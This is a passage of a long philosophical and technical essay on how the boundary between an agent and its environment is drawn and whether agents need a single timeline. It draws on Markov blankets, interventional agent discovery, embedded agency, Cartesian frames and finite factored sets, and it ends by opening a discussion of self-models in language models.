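The third row reflects a known problem in inferring goals from behaviour. A reward function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, so an observer needs another principle to rule it out, such as preferring the goal that best predicts what the system does.

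Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically, prove that agency depends on one, or offer a rule for choosing between frames. They call the choice arbitrary, which would be a problem for the self/other distinction.

### Relative or arbitrary?

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives a good example of a movable boundary. Programs that learn video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. With no change to the code, the shrinking step could count as part of the environment or part of the agent. The boundary could even run through the network, with the early layers outside the agent and the last few inside.

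Some standard quantities change all the same. In Jiang's smallest example, a learner faces situation A or situation B with equal probability and has only one available action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart and always predicts 0.5:

| | The agent observes A or B, then blurs them | The environment blurs A and B first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
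| Average squared error of the learner's prediction | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average reward that a standard theorem guarantees | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward the learner earns | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The value of each situation depends on the boundary, and the best policy generally does too. The average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on it, because an experimenter can measure that reward by running the policy and averaging the rewards.

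The self/other distinction works in much the same way. Suppose the heater fails to light 30% of the time. A failure is an external event if the agent is only the thermostat, but it is the agent's own failure if the agent includes the heater. Under either definition, the room ends up two degrees cooler than if the heater had lit, and an experimenter who chooses the signal at random will find that "on" warms the room by 1.4 degrees on average.

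So the distinction is relative in the way that speed is. A seated passenger moves at zero kilometres an hour relative to the train and perhaps 100 relative to the track, and both figures are objectively correct. The distinction would be arbitrary only if there were no reason to prefer one frame over another, and there often is one. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, where the activity determines whether the stick counts as part of the person.

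A learner has less freedom than an outside observer to choose where the agent ends. Its wiring determines which signals it can set directly, and it can affect everything else only through those signals. It can still learn that other things closely follow its signals, as when a robot program learned to predict a hammer along with the arm holding it.

### Systems that make their own boundary

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that if an outside agent has to define where a system ends, another agent has to define where that agent ends, and so on forever.

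Enactivists, who think of an agent as a product of its own activity, avoid the regress by holding that the system sets its own boundary, as a cell does when it rebuilds its membrane. *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) describes a loop in which the boundary maintains the conditions for the reactions that produce it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that the structures holding such a system together act, decay and regrow at different speeds.

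The case for a boundary of its own is stronger for the cell than for the thermostat, because the cell maintains itself. But self-maintenance doesn't remove every choice. A spider rebuilds both its web and its outer skeleton, and someone still has to decide whether the web is part of the spider. The regress is less serious than it seems, because a frame of reference is not an agent. The passenger has a speed relative to the track whether or not anyone measures it.

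*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates two questions. The first is whether a system is stable enough to have an inside, an outside and well-defined actions. The second is whether different actions would lead to different futures outside, which the paper measures by empowerment. Confusing the two can make a system look like an agent when it isn't one. For example, if a modeller treats the schedule of a heater on a fixed timer as a series of choices, the heater appears to have one bit of control at each step, but it has none because it can only follow the schedule.

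### Markov blankets

Statisticians have a way to look for a boundary without asking what anything is for. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates some internal variables from everything else. Once we know the values in the blanket, the internal variables carry no further information about the external ones:

P(internal, external | blanket) = P(internal | blanket) × P(external | blanket)

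An agent's blanket consists of sensory variables, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, which carry it outwards. With the internal and external variables, this gives four groups.

Suppose a thermostat has a one-bit memory, which is either "heat" or "rest". Arrows show direct influence:

weather → reading → memory → command → later temperature

weather → later temperature

The weather is cold or warm with equal probability, and the reading is correct 90% of the time. The memory is "heat" after 80% of cold readings and 20% of warm ones. In cold weather, the memory is therefore "heat" 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and in warm weather 26%. Someone who could see only the memory could guess the weather correctly 74% of the time.

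But after a cold reading, the memory is "heat" 80% of the time whatever the weather is. Once the reading is known, the weather adds no information about the memory. Similarly, any influence the memory has on the later temperature goes through the command. The reading (sensory) and the command (active) are therefore the memory's blanket.

In a graph like this one, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. Suppose someone adds a button, and the command is "on" if the memory is "heat" or a person presses the button. If the command is "on" and nobody pressed the button, the memory must be "heat". Once we know the command, then, knowing whether the button was pressed can help us infer the memory. The button therefore belongs to the memory's blanket even if it is on a different wall, so a statistical boundary need not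 follow the casing.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, apply the idea to systems that change over time. Internal variables respond only to one another and the boundary, and external variables do the same. They conclude that the two sides are independent once we know the boundary's whole path. But their equations let every boundary variable respond to both sides, and such a variable would link the two sides as the command linked the memory and the button. The conclusion does hold if external variables affect only the sensory part of the boundary and internal variables affect only the active part.

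The whole path matters because a snapshot of the boundary is usually not enough. If the thermostat's memory stores an average of recent readings and the walls store recent warmth, someone who knows only the present reading and command can still learn something about the walls from the memory, but someone who knows the full history of readings and commands cannot. Finding the boundary therefore involves time even before learning is considered.

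Beck and Ramstead say that a Markov blanket shows only a possible division into two interacting systems. Even a stone has one. The definition treats the two sides alike, just as the formalism of plasticity and empowerment treats agent and environment alike, so it doesn't determine which side is the agent.

### Boundaries that leak and move

An obvious objection is that real boundaries leak. Perhaps sunlight warms the thermostat's circuits, so that after a cold reading the memory is "heat" 80% of the time in cold weather but 70% in warm weather. The weather now affects the memory without going through the thermometer, and strictly speaking the reading and the command are no longer a blanket. (What the thermostat learns through its thermometer isn't a leak.)

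One reply is to accept a small leak. In this example, someone who knows the cold reading and the command would learn less than 0.004 bits about the memory from the weather. A modeller who tolerates leaks of up to 0.01 bits can therefore keep the boundary.

This makes it possible to search for agents in unlabelled data, an approach known as unsupervised agent discovery:

1. Discard variables that hardly change.
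2. Group the rest by how much information they share.
3. Test whether each group has a blanket, within the tolerance.
4. If the test fails, use fewer and larger groups and try again.
5. Sort the variables of each group into sensory, active and internal ones.

In simulations of simple controllers, this search tends to merge agents that interact or share resources. It also merges agents that behave identically, so a field of solar panels that all turn with the sun is classified as one agent. An unrecorded common cause can put the boundary in the wrong place, and variables that rarely change are easy to misclassify. The result also depends on the chosen tolerance, since a larger one allows more boundaries to pass.

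Boundaries also move. A flame travels along a fuse, and a living thing replaces its material, so neither can be defined by a fixed list of particles. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm therefore labels each small element as internal, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. It searches for the labelling that gives the simplest account of the system. In simple numerical tests, it correctly labelled a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the swinging balls of a Newton's cradle.

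Beck and Ramstead say that this removes the need for arbitrary boundaries drawn by the user. The choice between boundaries does depend on the data, but the user still decides what to record and accepts simplicity as the standard. They also want the result to agree largely with human intuition. These choices are also a frame, though a much less arbitrary one than a line drawn by hand.

### Changing what actions do

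Both searches rely only on observation, while *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if someone widened the pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right once, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it chose 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can change either number and see what the mouse does:

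| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

If the mouse's policy follows the last column, the mouse is an agent. Further interventions reveal what it wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify every decision and every goal among the chosen variables under certain assumptions, including that each agent always responds optimally.

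The mouse makes a single decision, so an agent in this sense doesn't need a task with several steps, but it does need some way to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse in the grid repeatedly until its behaviour settles, which takes time. But an experimenter could just tell a person that the ice had changed. The definition includes a modest self/other distinction, in that the policy has to depend on what the agent's own actions do, but it doesn't require a self-model.

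The thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still send "on" when the room is cold. Its engineer would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same is true of most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is frozen and won't adapt if its environment changes, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. The agent's boundary here is in time, since it depends on how much of the system's past we include.

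It also depends on the choice of variables, and Abel and colleagues use this as evidence for the second row of their table. Kenton and colleagues imagine a model whose variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. In this model, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the goal. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing only accuracy makes the thermometer the goal.

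However, some descriptions are wrong. Another of their one-step examples has a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which picks the action with the highest prediction. The method finds two agents, because the critic adapts when actions start to have different effects, while the actor adapts only to the critic. A coarser model that leaves out the critic finds one agent that tries to influence the reward. Both models are accurate, but a diagram that shows the critic as an agent and the actor as a non-agent is wrong, and would falsely imply that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Modellers can choose which variables to include, but experiments can then show that an answer is false. This is strong evidence that the boundary is relative to the choice of variables but not arbitrary.

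The method can miscount agents. It counts a human and a robot that share a goal as one agent, and it can miss an agent whose choices affect its own payoff only by changing how another agent decides.

It also relies on a distinction between a policy and the events it responds to. In a comment on DeepMind's *Discovering Agents*, a shorter account of the same work, a reader objected that this distinction is unclear, because a reflective agent can change its policy in response to a single event. Suppose a thermostat has an extra rule: if the room cools after "on", it swaps the two commands from then on. If someone reverses the heater's wiring, so that "off" lights it and "on" puts it out, the thermostat will soon be heating the room again. The thermostat has adapted its policy, and is therefore an agent, if its policy is the rule it currently uses at each step, but not if its policy covers whole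 histories, since the swap was then part of the policy all along.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticize the method because modellers must draw this line by hand and because it gives only a yes or no. Their alternative measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal. A mouse that sees where the cheese is and moves at random scores 0. One that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, but the modeller still has to choose which variable might be the decision.

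### The agent inside its world

So far, we have treated the boundary as something an observer finds, but an agent that reasons about the world has to deal with it from the inside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and observes only through the screen. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and can reason about and modify herself.

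Standard theories describe agents like Alexei. The best-known ideal is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers.

Emmy's difficulties can arise in a single decision. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. If it knows that it will take the five, the probability that it takes the ten is zero. Calculating what would follow from taking the ten then means dividing zero by zero, as in the learner's prize-or-frog problem.

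An agent that uses proofs can do worse. Suppose a program takes the five if it can prove that the five gets it more money than the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If this statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. Both halves would then be true, the second because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the program can prove that the statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. Given enough time, the program finds a proof of the statement and takes the five.

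Alexei avoids this trap because he treats his action as an input to the game. Intervention also avoids it, since setting the action to "ten" from outside gives ten dollars, but someone has to decide what to set. Suppose Emmy has a double with the same program and the same experiences. She could count only her own body as herself and treat the double's choice as a fact about the world, or she could count every running copy of her program, in which case she controls both choices. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the open problems of decision theory. Where Emmy draws the boundary can change which action is best for her, so she can't leave it to an observer.

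### An environment that runs the agent

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) mathematically describes an agent inside its environment. The description starts with a "universal-local environment", which is universal because it can carry out any computation, and local because each small part changes by the same rule in response to nearby parts only. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours.

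An embedded agent is a pattern of activity in a finite part of such a world. Some cells are its input, some are its output, and others hold its internal state. The environment's rule updates all of them. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the pattern is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, acting on an environment it can only partly observe, if the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal ones before the next update. Under this condition, we can describe Emmy's situation in Alexei's terms.

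The condition refers to time. Influence in the Game of Life spreads by one cell per step, so the number of outside cells that can affect a block of 10 by 10 cells depends on how far ahead we look:

| Steps ahead | Outside cells that can affect the block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 96 |
| 10 | 800 |

An agent that occupies this block and takes ten steps to update has to count all 800 cells as input. A faster agent could have a much thinner boundary.

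Every finite block, even an empty patch of the grid, has a boundary of this kind. As with Markov blankets, once someone has picked out the block, its boundary is a fact about the world, but it doesn't show that there is an agent inside.

An agent in such a world is always smaller than the world. The block has 100 cells, and so about 10^30 possible states, but it still can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore want agents to keep learning, and propose a measure called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past behaviour. Behaviour scores highly if it is complex but predictable from the past. Using an approximation based on prediction errors, they prove that an agent maximizing interactivity does worse if it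 stops learning. They acknowledge that the link between interactivity and adaptability in general is speculative.

In the experiments, the agent observes only its own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, but it collapsed in networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear component. The order of events is essential to this task because the agent has to learn from its past to predict its future. Yet the agent can keep learning without anything external to distinguish from itself.

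## Does an agent need a single timeline?

In the Game of Life, every cell updates at the same moment. The thermostat example also assumed a single clock, with a command following each reading. John Wentworth argues in *Against Time in Agent Models* (johnswentworth, 2022) that a single clock doesn't suit an agent whose parts work in parallel, because two events often have no fixed order. If he is right, premise 1 of the original argument, that an agent's inputs come in an order, holds only in a weaker form.

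### Two programs and one database

Wentworth's example comes from programming. A database contains the word "foo", and a cache holds a quick copy of it. Two programs run at once. An updater replaces "foo" with "bar" in the database and then writes "bar" to the cache. A reader reads the database and then copies what it found to the cache. Each program does its own two steps in a fixed order, but nothing coordinates the programs, so there are six possible sequences:

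| Sequence | Word the reader finds | Word left in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Replace, write "bar", read, copy | bar | bar |
| Replace, read, write "bar", copy | bar | bar |
| Replace, read, copy, write "bar" | bar | bar |
| Read, replace, write "bar", copy | foo | foo |
| Read, replace, copy, write "bar" | foo | bar |
| Read, copy, replace, write "bar" | foo | bar |

In the fourth sequence, the cache ends up with a word that is no longer in the database.

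Wentworth gives a short proof that no single timeline can represent what the programs guarantee:

1. The updater might replace "foo" before or after the read, so the best a timeline can do is put both at the same moment.
2. The updater might also write "bar" to the cache before or after the read, so this step has to go at that moment too.
3. The updater's two steps would then be simultaneous, but it always does one after the other.

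The steps have only a partial order. Wentworth represents such an order with a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a small local computation, and the arrows show which computations depend on which. An agent is a chunk of this graph. As a first approximation, its boundary is a Markov blanket, though Wentworth adds that this is not quite right.

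He rejects a single shared time, but not order itself. Each program still has its own sequence, and every arrow still runs from earlier to later. Leslie Lamport's *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system* had already shown that "happened before" is a partial order in systems of this kind. It also described clocks that can extend this to a total order, in which one event in every pair comes before the other. A programmer can therefore construct a single timeline, but some of the order in it will be a convention.

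### Objections from readers

The partial order doesn't show why the cache sometimes goes wrong. When the reader finds "bar", the updater has influenced it, so the graph for that run needs an arrow from the updater to the reader, which isn't needed when the reader finds "foo". The graph must therefore either change from run to run or include whatever determines the timing.

Leon Lang raised a related objection in the comments on *Against Time in Agent Models*. In a standard causal model, each variable depends only on its direct causes and independent noise, so its value can't depend on the order in which computations run. He later added that he had probably misread the post, which seems to propose a graph without that dependence but doesn't explain how to build one.

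An older model by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen allows the order in which agents act to vary. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) contrasts it with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, where the order is fixed in advance. Witsenhausen starts from what each agent knows and asks whether any order fits. According to *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020), he calls a system causal if what each agent knows when it acts never depends on the decisions of agents that have yet to act. The order can differ between situations. For instance, a coin toss might determine whether the reader or the updater gets to the database first.

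Witsenhausen proved that in a causal system, the agents' policies always jointly produce an outcome. Without any order among the agents' actions, the policies may not produce one. Suppose two thermostats each respond to the other's present command. If the first copies the second and the second does the opposite of the first, no pair of commands obeys both rules.

Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, pointed out that some computers behave more strangely than Wentworth's example. Suppose X and Y are both 0. One program writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while another writes 1 to Y and then reads X. In any sequence of these four steps, the program that writes later reads after both writes, so it must read a 1. Yet on some machines, both programs can read 0.

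Kumar's explanation is that a write takes more than one step, so one program can finish issuing a write before the other can see it. If we treat each write's issue and arrival as separate events, we can put everything in order again. Whether a set of events has an order can therefore depend on how finely we describe them.

AlexMennen compared Wentworth's partial order to the one in physics. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so no signal can pass between two events that happen 300 kilometres apart and half a millisecond apart by one observer's clock. Another observer, moving fast enough relative to the first, would see those events in the opposite order. All observers agree on the order of events at a single place. So an agent small enough to count as a point has a single timeline of readings and commands, but an agent that spans a continent does not.

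Donald Hobson added that the graph would fail in a world with time loops, where an event could be one of its own causes. Wentworth's proposal therefore requires at least that causes never form a loop.

### Cartesian frames

Other formalisms start with no order at all. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a framework in which the agent has a set of options, the environment has a set of options, and each pair of options produces one possible world. In their example, a driver chooses between two roads, and a number shows how much she likes each result:

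| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The table doesn't show whether the weather is settled before or after the driver chooses. The mathematics doesn't make the driver the agent either, since swapping the rows and columns exchanges agent and environment, as in the formalism of plasticity and empowerment.

A frame can still describe a series of actions if each row is a whole policy and each world is a whole history, as in the table of the thermostat's eight policies. *Time in Cartesian Frames* uses a game in which two players build a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Yosef has eight policies because he can start with 0 or 1 and can follow any of four rules for the last digit: always 0, always 1, copy Zoe's digit, or choose the opposite. Zoe has four rules for responding to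 his first digit.

In this framework, an agent can observe a fact if it can make any of its choices depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two of its options, it must have another that works like one of them when the fact is true and like the other when it is false. By this definition, Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit. He has policies that start with 0 and others that start with 1, but none that starts with 0 if Zoe picks 0 and with 1 if she picks 1.

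To represent a later moment in the game, we treat Yosef's first digit as part of the environment. The environment now has four options, one for each combination of the first two digits. Yosef chooses a third digit for each option, so he has 2⁴ = 16 policies. He no longer controls the first digit, but he can now observe both earlier digits before his last move.

In general, as we move more of an agent's past into its environment, the set of facts it can control never grows and the set it can observe never shrinks. The post describes time as a sort of ritual in which the agent gives up control of the world in exchange for the ability to respond to it.

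The account already assumes a timeline, because the modeller has to supply a sequence of stages and say which facts become fixed at each one. Garrabrant later judged that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time.

### Recovering order from independence

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, tries to infer the order instead. The thermostat can illustrate his smallest example. Suppose someone finds 1,000 undated records that show only whether the command was "on" or "off" and whether the heater was lit:

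| | Heater lit | Heater unlit |
|---|---|---|
| Command "on" | 630 | 70 |
| Command "off" | 30 | 270 |

The command and the heater's state are related, but this alone doesn't show which came first. Garrabrant's method also considers questions whose answers follow from those two, such as whether the heater's state matched the command. It matched for 90% of the "on" commands and 90% of the "off" commands, so whether they matched is independent of the command. It is not independent of the heater's state, because they matched in 95% of the records where the heater was lit but only 79% of those where it was unlit.

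A factorization is a set of questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. The command and the heater's obedience form a factorization here. If the command was "on" and the heater disobeyed, for example, it must have been unlit. Garrabrant defines the history of a question as the smallest set of these factors that settles its answer:

| Question | History |
|---|---|
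| What was the command? | Command |
| Did the heater obey? | Obedience |
| Was the heater lit? | Command and obedience |

One question is strictly before another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's. The command is therefore before the heater's state. Garrabrant proves that this order holds in every factored set that fits the pattern of independence, including those with details that the records leave out.

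Pearl's methods can also infer order from statistics, but they begin with a chosen list of variables. Without data from interventions, their basic form can't handle variables that determine one another, as these three do. Garrabrant's method handles them easily. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) later develops the approach as an alternative to causal graphs for describing a system at several levels of detail.

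The method relies on independence that reflects the structure of the world, not a numerical coincidence. If half of the commands had been "on", the four numbers in the table would have been 450, 50, 50 and 450. Obedience would then be independent of both the command and the heater's state, and the same reasoning would put the command before the state and the state before the command. No factored set fits that pattern. Garrabrant acknowledges a similar problem when four possibilities are equally likely. A fair coin is therefore a bad source of commands for this method, although it is a good way to find out what a heater does.

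"Before" also has an unusual meaning here. Whether the heater obeys counts as coming before whether it is lit, although we would learn both at the same moment. Neither the command nor the obedience comes before the other. Garrabrant suggests that the relation may also show which concepts are more basic and which we construct from them.

More importantly, this order does not establish influence. As with the beeping device and its lamp, a power surge could be the hidden cause of both events. If surges triggered every "on" command and also lit the heater nine times out of ten, the records could be identical, and the method would still put the command first, even if the command did nothing.

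Garrabrant also uses factored sets to define observation without referring to a signal that arrives before a choice. Take the thermostat's choice of what to do if the room is cold. In his terms, this choice observes that the room is cold if it meets two conditions. It must not affect whether the room is cold, and in a warm room it must not affect anything relevant to the thermostat's goal. The thermostat can then choose as though the room were cold, because its choice matters only if the room is cold.

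Garrabrant hopes the same tools can resolve an apparent loop in decision-making. An agent chooses an action because of its effects, so the effects seem to come both before and after the choice. He separates the effects from the agent's rough model of them. The thermostat predicts that the room will get warmer, then sends "on", and then the room reaches 19 degrees.

These ideas are at an early stage. Garrabrant calls his section on applications speculative, and the main theorems cover only finite sets. He also did not know whether any procedure could always determine if a particular order follows from the data.

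### An agent's own actions as a clock

According to one thesis in the philosophy of physics, an agent's sense of time comes from its actions, which reverses the original argument. *Stepping down from mere appearance* (Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn, 2023) describes a simple physical learner with sensors and with actuators that act on the world. Each action also drives an internal learning machine, which simulates the sensation that should follow. If the real sensation differs, the learner adjusts the machine before its next action. This closely resembles the comparator model of how animals detect what they caused.

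To learn anything, the agent has to match each sensor record with the action it belongs to. Shrapnel and colleagues argue that this indexing puts the sensor records in time order, so the actuator works as a clock. The agent does not need a separate internal clock to track time in the outside world. They add that an agent that acted at random times could match its records just as well.

That is true of matching, but predicting what happens between actions requires some measure of duration as well as a sequence. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees, the outdoor air is at 8 and the heater is off. By the equation used earlier, the room will cool to 17 degrees after one step, 16.1 after two and 15.3 after three. A thermostat that counts only its own commands, and sends them at irregular intervals, can't tell which of these temperatures to expect.

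Matching commands with readings doesn't by itself produce a sequence either, because the matched pairs can be in any order. In the model, the sequence comes from the learning machine, which changes irreversibly after each action and wastes energy as it does so. Shrapnel and colleagues have therefore shown how an agent might come to represent time, but they start from physical processes that already have a direction in time.

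Following the philosopher Jenann Ismael, they draw the much stronger conclusion that no complete description of the world is independent of agents and their ways of representing it. This does not follow from the model. A ship's captain may learn the shape of a coast only by sailing along it, but the coast does not depend on the voyage.

The more modest part of Shrapnel and colleagues' argument still matters for the self/other distinction, because an agent that orders its sensations by its actions must already be able to recognize its own actions. The distinction would then come before the timeline. The researchers do allow that a passive agent might build a causal model if something else supplied the order of events, though they think this would be very difficult in a complex environment.

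In *How Do We Observe Relational Observables?*, Adlam (2024) also connects time to action, in the context of general relativity and quantum gravity. She argues that an embodied agent must experience herself as located at a time. The agent therefore needs a "now", but the rest of the universe need not share it.

### Living things that run at several speeds

Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson defend the importance of time in *A Matter of Time*. They write about self-reference in living things, by which they mean that an organism makes the parts that make it. For example, a cell's enzymes drive the reactions that keep it going, and the cell must use some of those reactions to replace its enzymes.

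Self-reference can lead to time because some self-referential rules are paradoxical without it. The rule "be on if and only if you are off" has no consistent answer as a timeless statement, but following it repeatedly produces on, off, on, off. An old-fashioned electric buzzer works this way. The current pulls a contact open, which cuts off the current and lets the contact close again. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) likewise avoids apparent paradoxes by treating self-reference as a process in time.

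Some self-reference needs no time. The equation x = x/2 + 3 defines x in terms of itself, and x = 6 satisfies it without any process. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that not all formal self-reference involves time. Their stronger argument is that the parts of living things wear out. An enzyme works for only so long, and the cell has to replace it before too many others fail. A diagram can show which parts make which others without representing time, but no physical organism can carry out all of that production at once.

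They therefore give each process in the diagram its own delay. Some parts must act quickly enough to control a process and last long enough for the organism to replace them. López-Díaz and Gershenson express this by requiring at least one difference between the delays to be positive and at least one to be negative. This condition rules out very little because, as they define the differences, it holds whenever two particular processes that help to produce each other have different delays.

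The result is a network of probabilities in which the state of one process affects others after various delays. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that these delays do not amount to a global rule that updates everything at once, and on this point they agree with Wentworth. They place their processes in ordinary physical time from the start, whereas Garrabrant tries to derive time.

Even if they are right, a self-maintaining system is not necessarily an agent. When López-Díaz and Gershenson remove sensing and response from their diagram, the remaining system can still produce its own parts. They call it autonomous but not fully an agent, because it can't adjust how it interacts with its environment. Their argument also doesn't apply directly to a thermostat, since someone else repairs it.

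### Agents that last and agents that plan

For people, acting over time involves more than a series of events. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, distinguishes two ways agency can extend over time. An agent can last for a while, and it can understand and care about distant times.

Acting over a long period and looking ahead don't require each other. A pigeon pecking at seeds is concerned only with the seeds in front of it, yet it feeds for a long period and benefits from the food later. Ferrero imagines an agent that exists just long enough to perform one action but can choose that action for its effects years ahead. Such an agent can make a plan, but it has to leave the rest to others and can't make corrections later.

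People persist over time and make plans, but Ferrero argues that this is still not enough. You can act, decide or change your mind only in the present. He calls each short-lived centre of experience and decision a temporal self. If someone decides in January to write a book, their January self can't renew that decision in June. The June self has to accept the plan or abandon it.

The June self gains nothing by reasoning that it is the same person as the January self. If this means only that one life continues from January to June, a person can meet that condition and still change their mind completely. If it means that the person is committed to a unified life, the June self must already share that commitment for the argument to work. Ferrero concludes that a person has to maintain this kind of unity at each moment, and that adults usually do so without noticing. He contrasts this unity with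 a looser arrangement in which a person's temporal selves cooperate like separate people.

Ferrero's temporal selves follow one another in a single sequence, although neighbouring ones overlap. This suits a person, who has one present at a time, but would suit a large company less well because its offices make decisions in parallel.

Even one person's plan doesn't have to be a single sequence of steps. Ferrero notes that different steps, or the same steps in a different order, can sometimes produce the same outcome. A cook can chop the vegetables before or after boiling the water, as long as both are ready before the vegetables go into the pan. The plan is a partial order of steps, which the cook turns into a sequence by carrying it out.

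### Total, partial and derived order

The views differ in how much order they need and where they get it:

| View | Kind of order | What it orders |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a single clock | Total | Readings and commands |
| *Against Time in Agent Models* | Partial | Local computations |
| *Time in Cartesian Frames* | Total, supplied by the modeller | Facts that have become fixed |
| Garrabrant | Partial, derived from independence | Questions about the world |
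| Shrapnel and colleagues | Derived from the agent's actions | Sensor records |
| *A Matter of Time* | Partial, with a delay for each process | The production and use of an organism's parts |
| Ferrero | Total for one person's life, often partial for a plan | Temporal selves and steps in a plan |

None of them requires one timeline for everything an agent does. Suppose one thermostat controls heaters in two rooms that do not affect each other, and five events happen in each room. The two series of events can interleave in 252 ways, but which one occurs does not affect what either heater does. The thermostat needs to track only the order of events within each room.

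If someone opens a door between the rooms, warmth from the kitchen can reach the bedroom, so a kitchen command can affect a later bedroom reading. The order of events across the rooms then matters too. So premise 1 needs an order only between events that might influence one another. A learner that doesn't yet know whether the door is open has good reason to record the order across the rooms, because that order is part of its evidence about the door.

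## Can a system trained on a fixed dataset form a model of itself?

The thermostat learned from a record of its own commands, but a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. For most of its training, nothing it does changes which text it gets next. If a self-model could form only in a learner that separates its own effects from everything else, a language model should not have one until it starts to act. Developers train these models in stages and sometimes release the intermediate versions, so researchers can look for signs of a self-model before and after feedback begins.

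### What a model influences at each stage

In pretraining, the model reads a huge collection of documents and learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one). The words within a document have an order, but the documents do not form a sequence. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares reading them to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. If the model predicts "rain" and the document has "snow", the model reads "snow" next, so its prediction has no effect on its later input. Premise 1 of the argument therefore holds within each document, but premise 2 fails. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) concludes that pretraining gives a model no incentive to recognize its own output or to model the consequences of that output.

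Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues to learn next-word prediction, but on good answers to users' requests. Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Both methods can use a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

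| Stage | What comes in order | What the model influences | Does the network change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Words within each document | Nothing it reads | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Words within each recorded answer | Nothing it reads | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own words, any results from tools, and a score | Its later input and its score | Yes |
| Use as an agent | Its own words, users' messages and results from tools | Its later input and the world outside | Usually not |

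The division is imperfect, because text a model writes can end up in the training data of its successors. Kulveit and colleagues regarded this as a very slow loop from action to perception. They predicted that faster loops would make models more self-aware.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The main counterargument comes from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues' *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They accept that a system has to intervene to discover what causes what, but they ask whether it could learn how to intervene from recorded data, as someone might learn to run experiments by reading a textbook.

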